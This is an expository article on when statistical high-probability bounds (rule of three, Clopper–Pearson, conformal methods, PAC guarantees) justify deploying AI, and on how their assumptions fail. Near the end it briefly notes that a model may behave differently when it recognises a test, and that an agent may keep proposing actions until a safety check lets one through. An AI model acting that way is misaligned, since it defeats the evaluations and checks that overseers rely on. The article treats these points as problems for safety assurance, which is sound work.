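# When a high-probability bound counts as a safety guarantee for deployed AI

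## What a high-probability bound says

A high-probability bound on a system's failures has the form "with confidence at least 1 − δ, the failure probability per use is at most ε (epsilon)". The failure probability per use is the chance that one use, picked at random from a stated distribution of uses, ends in a predefined kind of failure. δ (delta) is the chance that the method used to derive the bound produces a false one. Computer scientists call such a bound "probably approximately correct", or PAC, when they prove it for a learned system from a finite sample. "Probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

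Statisticians have used high-probability bounds since the 1930s. They matter for artificial intelligence because of how developers release models. Every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model, as Kaur notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), and regulators have begun to base oversight decisions on them. An evaluation may cover a few hundred or a few thousand cases, but the deployed model may handle millions or billions. A bound turns the test result into a claim about that later use, but it is hard to know when the claim is strong enough to justify deployment.

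Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 3,000 requests and finds no failure. If the true failure probability were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of a clean run would be 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, which is just under 5%. Higher failure rates make a clean run less likely still. The company may therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability per use is at most 1 in 1,000. Here ε is 0.001 and δ is 0.05. (The smallest number of clean tests that supports this statement is 2,995, by Kaur's calculation.)

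The company has not shown that the chatbot never fails. Nor has it shown that the chatbot fails about once in 1,000 uses, because the true rate could be zero. A "failure" is whatever the grader marks as one, and the grader may be a list of forbidden words, a second AI model or a person. The company has therefore learned nothing about failures that its grader cannot recognise.

### Two probabilities

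In symbols, the bound has one probability inside another:

Pr over tests [ Pr over uses (failure) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability concerns future uses of one fixed system. The outer probability concerns the random choice of test requests, since a different 3,000 might have given a different result. A company can make δ smaller by collecting more test cases without making the system any safer.

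"95% confidence" means that the testing procedure gives a true bound in at least 95% of runs, not that this particular chatbot has a 95% chance of being within the limit. If the company tests 1,000 versions of its chatbot on 3,000 requests each, and every version has a true failure probability of 1 in 900, slightly worse than the limit, about 36 versions will pass without a failure by luck. Those 36 will receive the bound "at most 1 in 1,000", which is false for all of them. The other 964 will show at least one failure and receive a higher bound, which is true. The procedure still meets its 95% guarantee, because it gave a false bound in fewer than 5% of the runs.

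*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) calls this misreading the "fundamental confidence fallacy". Confidence describes how a procedure performs over many repetitions and does not carry over to a single result. In 1937 Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory, considered whether the true value lies within the calculated limits with the stated probability, and answered "obviously in the negative". Arthur Bowley complained that the "confidence" might be a "confidence trick", since people want to know the chance that the true value lies within the limits, and the theory does not give that chance. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that an analyst who wants it must add a prior distribution, an assumption about how plausible the various failure rates were before the test.

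Few readers of statistics interpret confidence intervals correctly. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, and about 2% recognised all six as false. Experience made no meaningful difference. Other researchers have criticised that questionnaire, but in surveys that asked American medical residents and nursing teachers different questions, correct-answer rates were only about 12% to 46%. A company board may well misinterpret "95% confidence" in a safety report too.

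A neural network's confidence score reflects the network's internal computation on one input, and neither ε nor δ can be determined from it. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of safety checks for robots, gives the example of a model that interprets an instruction with high confidence but ignores a workplace safety rule.

### Notation

Besides ε and δ, two counts matter: n, the number of test cases, and N, the number of uses a guarantee must cover. Notation varies between papers, and some use ε and δ for other things. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a statistical certificate for regulators. *SAFER* (2025) is a method for controlling how often a language model's set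 of candidate answers contains no acceptable one.

| Source | Failure probability | Confidence | Possible confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazeri and colleagues | p | 1 − α | p is the true probability, not a ceiling on it |
| Levy and Perl | δ | 1 − α | ε is the range of inputs that the certificate covers |
| *SAFER* | α | 1 − δ | α is a failure rate here and a confidence term in the other two |

The swapped notation in Levy and Perl is the most likely to mislead. They discuss certifying a system for δ = 10⁻⁹, meaning at most one failure in a billion. A reader used to the more common notation would think this meant near-certainty about the test, and would miss that it limits the system's failure rate.

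### Five questions about any bound

Whatever the source of a bound, its value for a deployment decision depends on the answers to these questions:

- Over which cases does the probability range?
- How many uses must the bound cover?
- How severe is a failure?
- What happens if an assumption is false?
- Who chose the acceptable level?

A high-probability bound must specify the cases it covers, because a probability has no meaning until someone has said what varies at random. For a language model, this can be the prompt or the answer, since most models choose their words partly by chance and may answer the same prompt differently each time. Nazeri and colleagues point out that earlier studies sampled prompts from a dataset, whereas their own bounds hold one prompt fixed and consider the model's random answers to it. The two failure rates can differ greatly, since a model with a very low failure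 rate across all prompts may still fail half the time on one of them.

Kaur found a published result in which the difference mattered. The document that Anthropic released with its model Claude 2 reported a harmful response for 4 of 328 test prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than responses. Users receive responses, and the reported figures aren't enough to calculate the failure rate per response. NIST, the US standards agency, asks evaluators for a similar clarification. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, NIST's 2026 guidance distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from accuracy across a broader population of similar questions. A perfect score on a fixed set describes only that set, and only accuracy across the broader population calls for a bound.

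Generalizing from a sample to that broader population usually requires assuming that test cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every case comes from the same fixed distribution and no case affects the choice of another. Multiplying 0.999 by itself 3,000 times was valid only under this assumption. Real test sets often violate it because their makers write many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one variant will tend to handle the others. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, Kaur's approximate correction reduces the effective sample size to about 29% of the nominal one, so the 3,000 requests would be equivalent to fewer than 900 independent ones.

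Distribution shift, a difference between the cases in the test and the cases the system meets in use, can make a bound useless for deployment. Kaur argues this without statistics. If all of a system's failures occur on inputs that the test almost never includes but users submit constantly, the system will pass the test and then fail most of the time in use. Without a further assumption linking test and use, a clean test therefore places no limit on failures in deployment. Kaur also compared two public collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the real queries were mostly ordinary, while the collections imitate attackers, whose actual traffic nobody has published at scale.

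A carefully worded claim specifies the population of cases it covers. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to turn plain-language requirements into a formal engineering notation. The system succeeded in all 604 test cases. The paper concludes, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.5% for cases drawn from the same mixture of prompts and four models as the test, and adds that this bound does not extend to arbitrary inputs.

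The number of uses matters because ε is a rate. If the chatbot answers a million requests a day, a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 allows 1,000 failures a day. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent. This applies to δ as well as ε. Suppose a developer has one bound on harmful medical advice and another on leaks of private data, each with δ = 0.05. The chance that at least one of the two procedures gives a false bound is at most 0.10. *CENTRY* (2026), a mathematical framework for monitoring AI risk, divides its allowance in this way between detecting a dangerous episode and containing it. The sum is valid there only if both guarantees are conditional on compatible background information.

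ε does not distinguish a trivial failure from a fatal one. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, notes that a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than the same robot in the home of someone who needs care. Tests of ordinary size reveal little about tail risk, the risk from outcomes that are rare but severe. If the chatbot gave a catastrophic answer once in 100,000 uses, 3,000 tests would miss it 97% of the time. Wide deployment also increases tail risk. The workshop report compares one bad driver with a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all make the same unsafe choice because they share a software fault. Failures in such a fleet happen together, so an average rate per trip gives little idea of how many could occur on the worst day.

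A bound loses its justification entirely when one of its assumptions is false, even if the number happens to be right. The certificate that Levy and Perl propose relies on a method called RoMA, which estimates how often small random changes to an input make a neural network misclassify it. RoMA assumes that certain scores inside the calculation follow a bell curve. For language models whose input contained random typing errors, the scores often failed the test for a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer held. Yet in one exhaustive count, the estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the truth. Only an exhaustive count could show this accuracy, and such a count is infeasible for most systems.

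Tests cannot determine the acceptable level, ε. Levy and Perl want a public authority to fix it before testing begins. They compare this to setting a speed limit, which a society does knowing that some people will still die on the road, because it also values being able to travel. A developer who chooses ε after seeing the results will tend to pick a level that the system passes.

### Three things called a guarantee

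Engineers sometimes use "guarantee" to mean a proof that failure is impossible under stated assumptions. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a system against a precise specification, aims to provide this. Researchers have applied it to a family of small neural networks that help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda that grew out of a conference with participants from 11 countries, describes the result as "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". Such a guarantee has no ε, so the only doubt is whether the assumptions hold.

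A bound on the probability of failure is weaker than a guarantee that failure will not happen, but it is often called a safety guarantee too. Levy and Perl use that term for their certificate, although it permits failures up to the chosen rate. In 2025, the *Singapore Consensus* expressed hope for risk bounds on AI like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but stated that the methods then available could not give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced models.

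In ordinary life, a guarantee is a commitment that someone is accountable for. A manufacturer's promise to pay for any damage is a guarantee even if the manufacturer doesn't know the failure rate. A researcher who publishes a correct bound has made no such promise and may owe nothing when the system fails. Levy and Perl connect bounds to accountability when they write that fixing an acceptable failure probability has "direct civil liability implications", though they leave the details of liability to others. Deploying a system because of a bound means using a statistical statement to support a commitment, and the bound alone does not explain why it should.

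An assurance case, also called a safety case, provides that explanation. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for "a specific purpose and operating context" (*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, 2026). According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and in that tradition the argument accompanies a system from early development until it goes out of service. AI developers have started to adopt the practice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A bound can be one piece of evidence among several in such an argument. Feakins and colleagues give the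 example of aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they didn't crash during testing.

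## Bounds proved from test samples

The calculation behind the chatbot's clean run works for any limit and any confidence level. If the true failure probability per use is p, the chance that n independent tests produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is larger than ε, that chance is smaller than (1 − ε)ⁿ. The developer therefore picks n so that (1 − ε)ⁿ is at most δ, and announces the limit ε only if every test is clean. A system that fails more often than ε then has a chance of at most δ of slipping through. Solving for n gives

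n ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/δ) / ε

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is ln 20, or very nearly 3, so the developer needs about 3/ε clean tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Limit on failures per use (ε) | Clean tests at 95% confidence | Clean tests at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 688 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6,905 |
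| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 69,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 6.9 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 6.9 billion |

Raising confidence by cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% slightly more than doubles the number of tests needed, while each tenfold cut in the failure rate ε multiplies it by ten. A laboratory can run three million automated tests on a language model, but three billion would take 95 years at one test a second, or five weeks on a thousand machines, and something would still have to grade every answer.

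Public test sets are far smaller than this. The largest of the eight that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, and a run with no failures on it supports an upper limit on the failure rate of only about 1 in 700. For AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, the limit is 1 in 174. A run with no failures on AdvBench also does little to distinguish between low failure rates, since a system that fails once in 1,000 uses is 0.77 times as likely to produce one as a system that fails once in 2,000. Quantifying rarer failures requires extrapolating beyond the sample, which takes further assumptions.

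### When some tests fail

The clean-run formula is a special case of a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If k of n tests fail, their upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly δ:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. One failure in the chatbot company's 3,000 tests would raise its limit from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. The company would have needed about 4,740 tests to support a limit of 1 in 1,000 with one failure.

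The more familiar margin of error, based on the bell curve, is unreliable for rare failures. With no failures in the sample, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the system were perfect. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying control policies learned by trial and error, therefore uses Clopper–Pearson instead.

Nazeri and colleagues applied the same method to a language model's answers to one prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 but four at 1.0, and the bounds rose sharply. A bound therefore applies only to the model at the settings tested, and a company that raises the temperature after testing has to test again.

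Clopper–Pearson needs a yes-or-no verdict on each test. If the grader instead gives each answer a harm score between 0 and 1, a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality. With confidence 1 − δ, the true average score is at most the observed average plus √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). This works for any distribution of scores, but the bound is loose when failures are rare. For 3,000 tests with no harm at all, it gives a limit of 2.2%, about 22 times weaker than the exact Clopper–Pearson limit. A margin of one in a million would take 1.5 trillion tests. Hoeffding's inequality suits average scores where a margin of a percentage point or two is good enough. A low average doesn't rule out rare disasters, since an average of 0.001 is compatible with the worst possible harm once in every 1,000 uses.

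### When the data also choose the system

The bounds so far apply to a system that was fixed before testing began. In machine learning, developers usually use data to help choose the system, and a system chosen because it did well on certain examples will look better on those examples than it is. Leslie Valiant's theory of learning, published in 1984, covers this case. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) traces the PAC guarantee to Valiant and to older statistical work on tolerance regions, ranges that contain a stated share of a population with a stated confidence.

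The simplest PAC theorem extends the clean-run argument to a learning algorithm that has a list of H candidate rules and may pick any rule that makes no mistake on n examples. A single rule with an error rate above ε makes no mistake on n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. By the union bound, the chance that any such rule on the list makes no mistake is at most H(1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep that chance at or below δ, the algorithm needs about (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε examples. For a list of a million rules and an error limit of 1 in 1,000, that is about 16,800 examples, compared with 3,000 for a single rule.

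The number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of H, but it is still too high for a large neural network. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that ln H is about 11 billion, and the formula gives a requirement of 11 trillion examples. Theorists have better methods than counting settings, but the usual solution is to finish training first and then test the network on fresh cases. Because these cases had no influence on the network, H is 1 again and 3,000 tests are enough.

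*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) gives another way to keep the size of the network out of the calculation. It reduces each image to two numbers, the network's confidence score and the distance the image can be altered before the network changes its answer. It then looks for counterexamples, which are images with a high score and a short distance. The complexity of that search is measured by the VC dimension, which takes the place of ln H and is 2 for any network. If a sample of 989,534 images contains no counterexample, then with 99% statistical confidence, at most 1% of confidently classified images are less robust than stated. This limit holds for every confidence score that enough of the sample reaches.

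The limits held on unseen test images in 211 of 230 trials on 40 networks. The researchers suspect that most of the other 19 trials failed because their sample, made by adding random noise to existing images, didn't match the test images. Without the two groups of trials where they suspect this mismatch, there were 5 violations in 180 trials, or 2.8%, compared with the 1% allowed by the theory. In the million-image runs, they also measured distance by searching for a successful alteration. A search can miss the nearest one, so those limits apply only to alterations the search can find.

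### Building the test into the system

Seldonian algorithms make a safety test the last step of training. Philip Thomas and colleagues presented them in 2019, after a 2017 preprint called *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*. The user chooses δ and writes a function g that is positive when behaviour is unacceptable, but doesn't need to know which settings cause that behaviour. The algorithm splits its data in two, finds a candidate with the first part, and uses the second part to calculate an upper bound on g for that candidate. It returns the candidate if the bound is zero or less, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

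*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies this design to language models. Its g concerns the expected harmfulness of the model's responses, so a model can meet the constraint and still give some very harmful responses. δ limits how often the algorithm returns an unsafe system, but the share of returned systems that are unsafe can be higher than δ, as with the chatbot versions that passed by luck.

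Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s, changes a model's output from one answer to a set of answers without changing the model. For a model that suggests diagnoses, the developer collects 999 calibration cases with known diagnoses and scores how badly each true diagnosis fits the model's prediction. To include the true diagnosis 90% of the time, the developer sorts the scores and uses the 900th smallest as a cut-off. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis that scores at or below the cut-off. If the patient comes from the same population as the calibration cases, the score of the true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the list contains it with at least 90% probability.

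This argument holds regardless of the model's quality. A poor model produces long lists, though, and a list of every known disease is correct but useless. The argument requires only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, which is a slightly weaker condition than i.i.d. sampling.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the idea from missed answers to other kinds of loss. The developer has a dial that makes the system more cautious, and chooses the least cautious setting at which

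(total loss on n calibration cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss and α the limit on the expected loss. B stands in for the future case that nobody has seen. In a test on images of gut polyps, with 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the system missed an average of 9.87% of polyp pixels over 1,000 random splits of the data. The formula also shows why the method can't escape the arithmetic of rare events. Even if the calibration cases show no loss at all, a limit of one in a million needs at least 999,999 of them when B is 1.

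Conformal risk control requires that more caution never increases the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show with a constructed example that, without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible. The condition often fails; for example, a filter that deletes doubtful claims from a medical answer can raise the proportion of false claims if it deletes true ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) give a guarantee for such cases if the calibration is stable, which roughly means that changing one calibration case hardly changes the outcome.

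*Learn then Test* (2021) gives a high-probability bound without that condition on the loss. For each setting of the dial, the developer tests the hypothesis that the risk is above the limit, and deploys only a setting for which they can reject it. Testing many settings gives many chances of a lucky result, so the developer must correct for the number of settings, most simply by dividing δ by it. With 100 settings, the clean tests needed rise from about 3/ε to 7.6/ε. This increase is logarithmic in the number of settings, as it was in the number of rules on Valiant's list. If a more cautious setting never raises the risk, the developer can avoid the extra tests by using the method of *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021).

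Researchers now use such corrections for language models. *C-SafeGen* (2026) certifies a whole set of configurations for generating text. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) uses them to decide when a compressed model may answer in place of the full one. If no threshold passes, every case goes to the full model. The paper notes that this does not certify zero risk, because the compressed model then makes no decisions.

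### The calibration set actually drawn

Conformal prediction and conformal risk control give guarantees that average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. But a developer draws one set and relies on it for every later user. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the exact distribution of the success rate across calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the average success rate is 90%, but about 46% of calibration sets give a lower rate, and about 16% give a rate below 87%. With 999 cases, the rates lie much closer to 90%, but almost half are still below it. The missed share in the polyp experiment varied similarly, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If it roughly followed a bell curve, the system missed more than 10% in about 45% of the splits. Some of that variation comes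 from the choice of test images.

A PAC guarantee adds the missing δ. *TRAQ* (2023), a paper on a question-answering method, explains that the average guarantee might not hold for a specific calibration set, whereas a PAC guarantee holds with confidence 1 − δ for the set drawn. The developer in the diagnosis example can get a PAC guarantee by using roughly the 915th smallest score as the cut-off instead of the 900th. The lists then reach 90% coverage for at least 95% of calibration sets. This small change is worth making for a system with millions of users, because they all share the same calibration set and would all suffer from an unlucky one.

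A second drawback of the change is that the developer needs i.i.d. cases, not just exchangeable ones. The guarantee also depends on keeping the calibration cases separate from the training cases. "Full" conformal prediction uses the same cases for both, and Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates construct a scoring rule for which almost a fraction α of data sets lead to a success rate of zero. The rule is contrived, but it proves that full conformal prediction has no such guarantee in general.

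A PAC guarantee still does not bound the failure rate for any particular patient or prompt. The same textbook proves that a method that predicts a range for a number cannot guarantee 90% success on every individual input, whatever the data, unless the range is infinitely wide at least 90% of the time. The proof covers inputs that vary continuously, so that no exact input ever repeats. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) derives weaker guarantees from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can far exceed its average. For example, if a system fails on 1% of uses overall, at most 2% of inputs can have a failure chance of one half or more.

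### Time to the first unsafe output

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) combined several of these ideas in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* to study how many times a user can give a model the same prompt before it produces an unsafe answer. Their method predicts a lower bound on this number for each prompt. It guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ over the calibration data, that the first unsafe answer comes no earlier than predicted for about 90% of new prompts.

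The main difficulty is that a well-behaved model may give no unsafe answer within any practical number of attempts. Medical statisticians have the same problem when a trial ends before some patients die, and Davidov and colleagues borrow their methods. They decide before sampling how many answers to generate for each prompt, generating more where they expect to learn the most. Answers to one prompt may depend on each other, which allows for a user who keeps rephrasing a request. The prompts must be i.i.d., and the researchers must not extend the sampling for a prompt because of the answers they have seen.

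They tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, using 99,442 sentence openings as prompts, taken from a dataset made for measuring toxic language. They generated about 30 million completions, and a classifier called Detoxify marked each as toxic or not. Over five runs, the bounds held for close to the intended 90% of prompts at every budget tried. Uncalibrated predictions were too cautious on these data and not cautious enough on simulated data.

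The formal guarantee is weaker than the experiment suggests. The theorem subtracts a correction from the 90%. With about 20,000 calibration prompts and δ = 0.05, this correction is at least 3 percentage points. It grows to about 18 points if the bounds can be as high as 1,000 answers and the budget allows an average of only 100 answers per prompt. Davidov and colleagues note that the guarantee covers all prompts together and may fail for a selected group, so a company cannot pick out the prompts with the highest predicted bounds and treat them as safe.

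### How the sampling assumptions fail

All these theorems require that test cases resemble future cases, and small differences weaken the strictest bounds most. Suppose the distributions of test cases and real cases differ by at most Λ, meaning that no kind of case is more common in one than in the other by more than Λ. The failure probability in use is then at most ε + Λ. Three million tests without a failure support a limit of one in a million, but an unnoticed shift of 0.1% weakens it to about 1 in 1,000, which 3,000 such tests would support if there were no shift. The robustness limits of Blohm and colleagues are more fragile because they concern only confident predictions. By their formula, a shift of 0.1% raises the 1% limit to 12%, and a shift of 0.5% leaves no limit.

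Weighted conformal methods can correct for a known shift by giving more weight to the calibration cases that are more common in use. Prinster and colleagues apply this to a company replacing a safe model with an improved one. The weights are exact in this case because the company can calculate how much more likely the new model is to give each answer than the old one was. Their method caps this ratio, which limits how far the new model may depart from the old one. It assumes that the users and the environment stay the same.

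If the users change, the company has to estimate the weights, and large weights reduce the effective sample size. Suppose one kind of request makes up 1% of the 3,000 test prompts but half of real use. After reweighting, the standard formula gives an effective sample size of about 119 prompts. If the test contains no requests of that kind, reweighting cannot make up for their absence.

Users who search for failures also break the assumption, because each attempt depends on the result of the last. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred such probes has run one trial, not a hundred. A developer can still apply the clean-run formula to whole attack campaigns, each started afresh by a different attacker. Fifty-nine failed campaigns would show, with 95% confidence, that a campaign succeeds at most 5% of the time. This bound covers only attackers with the skill, tools and patience of those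 59, and later attackers may know new tricks. Kaur also warns that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, in which case even perfectly representative prompts would give misleading results.

Even without an attacker, the steps of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, depend on each other, because an early mistake changes everything after it. If 30 runs of 100 steps each produce no failures, treating all 3,000 steps as independent would give a limit of 1 in 1,000 per step. But only the runs are separate trials, and 30 runs without a failure support a limit of 9.5% per run. Runs aren't independent either if the agent keeps a memory or changes a database that later runs use. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists estimating bounds from such dependent records as an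 open problem. Some versions of Hoeffding's inequality allow dependence, but they limit the average risk of the steps already taken, not the risk of the next run.

The theorems also assume that the grader's verdicts are correct. If a grader catches only half of all failures, the true limit is twice the calculated one, and if it catches a tenth, the true limit is ten times the calculated one. A developer can measure the share it catches only with a collection of known failures, which is hard to assemble when failures almost never happen. False alarms are also a problem, because a grader that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 will almost certainly spoil a run of three million tests unless people recheck every flagged answer. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies Clopper–Pearson bounds to the grader itself, using separate sets of malicious and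 harmless prompts. Those bounds depend on the prompts being labelled correctly. Davidov and colleagues treated Detoxify's verdicts as correct because people could not have labelled millions of completions.

The easiest assumption to violate by accident is that the test set wasn't used to choose or change the model. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a model, all slightly worse than its limit, on separate samples, and each has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. Testing all 20 versions on one sample would change that figure, but the company would still favour the version whose risk the sample happens to understate. If engineers repair each failure found on the test set, a later clean run on the same set mainly shows that the repairs worked on those cases.

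One remedy is to divide δ by the number of versions, which requires a record of how many there were. Another is to choose the version on one sample and certify it on a second, which requires extra data. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* uses all the calibration data for its reported certificates, both to set up the candidate thresholds and to calculate their bounds. Its exact guarantee applies instead to a variant that splits the data.

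Repeated looks at a growing sample create the same bias. A company that meets a failure may decide to go on testing until the 95% limit looks acceptable. If it tests for long enough, the calculated limit will at some point fall below the true failure rate, whatever that rate is. Anytime-valid inference avoids this with limits that hold at every sample size at once, so the company may stop whenever it likes. A simple version assigns half of δ to the first look, a quarter to the second, and so on. By the tenth look, a run without failures has to be 3.3 times as long as in a test with a single planned look to give the same limit. Better methods reduce the extra testing, though at any given sample size their limits are still looser than those of a test whose length the company fixed in advance.

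## From one bound to many uses and many systems

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people query language models billions of times a day, so even a small failure probability can produce many failures. If an assistant handles a billion requests a day and its true failure probability per use is exactly one in a million, it will fail 1,000 times a day on average. This average is the number of uses, N, multiplied by the failure probability per use, ε, and it is the same whether or not the failures are independent.

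If they are independent, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

For the assistant, the chance of a day without any failure is about 1 in 10⁴³⁴. The union bound limits the chance of at least one failure to at most Nε, which here is 1,000. That is true but useless, because no probability exceeds 1. The bound is useful only when Nε is well below 1, where it nearly agrees with the exact formula.

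| Uses, with ε at 1 in a million | Expected failures (Nε) | Chance of at least one, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically certain |

For a million uses a day, Angell and colleagues equate the expected number of failures with the chance of at least one, and write that the chance is approximately Nε = 1. One failure a day is the correct average, but about 37% of days would have none, so the chance of at least one is about 63%.

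To keep the chance of any failure in a day below 1%, the assistant needs an ε of about 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 billion clean tests, as many requests as the assistant handles in 300 days. Covering a year at the same 1% takes about 110 trillion tests, or 300 years of traffic. In general, a developer who wants 95% confidence that the chance of any failure is below 1% must run about 300 clean tests for every use the guarantee covers. Testing alone can't support a promise of no failures at this scale, so the developer has to tolerate some failures or find another kind of evidence.

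### One δ per certificate

More use doesn't increase δ. Suppose the company plans to certify its assistant at ε = 10⁻¹¹ and δ = 5%. Before testing starts, the chance that the assistant will earn the certificate and then fail on its first day is at most δ + Nε, which is 6%. For the first ten days, the limit is 15%. Only Nε grows, because a bound on one fixed system is either true or false, and more use doesn't change that as long as the kinds of use stay the same. A company that wants the first-day limit below 1% has to reduce δ too. Splitting the 1% evenly between δ and Nε takes about a trillion clean tests.

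New versions do raise the chance that some certificate is false. Bensalem and colleagues note that a developer who updates the model inside a system must estimate the failure probabilities again from fresh runs. Each new certificate has its own δ, and by the union bound, the chance that at least one of K certificates is false is at most Kδ. A company that releases a version every week at δ = 5% could expect up to 2.6 false certificates a year. Dividing the 5% among the 52 versions keeps the chance of any false certificate that year at or below 5%. Each version then has a δ of about 0.1%, which takes only 2.3 times as many clean tests per version.

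The count has to include candidates that the company rejects. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) sets an error budget for a run in which a system repeatedly proposes improved versions of itself, and counts every selection decision against it. If a checker has three independent chances to accept a bad candidate, each with probability 1/4, it accepts at least once with probability 37/64, or 58%. A developer can make each decision more reliable by running a randomised checker many times and taking the majority verdict. To keep the total error probability across 1,000 decisions to 5%, 179 runs per decision are enough if the checker wrongly accepts a bad candidate at most a third of the time. Each run must use fresh randomness, and repetition doesn't help with a mistake that the checker makes every time.

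An AI agent can create the same problem within a single task by proposing actions until a safety check lets one through. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) shows that the risk depends on how the check's errors are related. With a 1% error rate and 20 unsafe proposals, the chance that at least one gets through is 18% if the errors are independent, and at most 20% however they are related. If the check errs on either all 20 proposals or none, the chance is still 1%.

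A system that keeps improving itself has no final version, so its δs must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, proves that when the gate is a classifier that can't fully separate safe updates from unsafe ones, making it stricter also makes it reject more good updates. In one example, with false-acceptance chances that add up to 1 over a million steps, the best possible classifier accepts about 87 good updates, while a gate that accepts only provably safe updates would accept about 500,000. The theorem assumes that the overlap between safe and unsafe updates doesn't shrink over time. A developer can shrink it by testing each new version for longer, and the number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. The result is therefore a limit on gates that have a fixed amount of evidence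 per update. However, a good version will pass the longer tests only if its failure rate is far below the limit.

### Picking winners from a poor field

A low δ doesn't ensure that most certified systems are safe. Suppose a company has 1,000 candidate systems, of which only 10 meet its limit. All 10 pass the test, and each of the 990 unsafe candidates passes with probability 5%. About 50 unsafe systems pass alongside the 10 safe ones, so about five in six of the systems that pass are unsafe. The guarantee still holds at δ = 5%, but so few candidates were safe that false passes outnumber true ones. With δ at 0.1%, about one unsafe system would pass alongside the 10 safe ones. To do this calculation in practice, the company would need some idea of how many candidates were safe to begin with.

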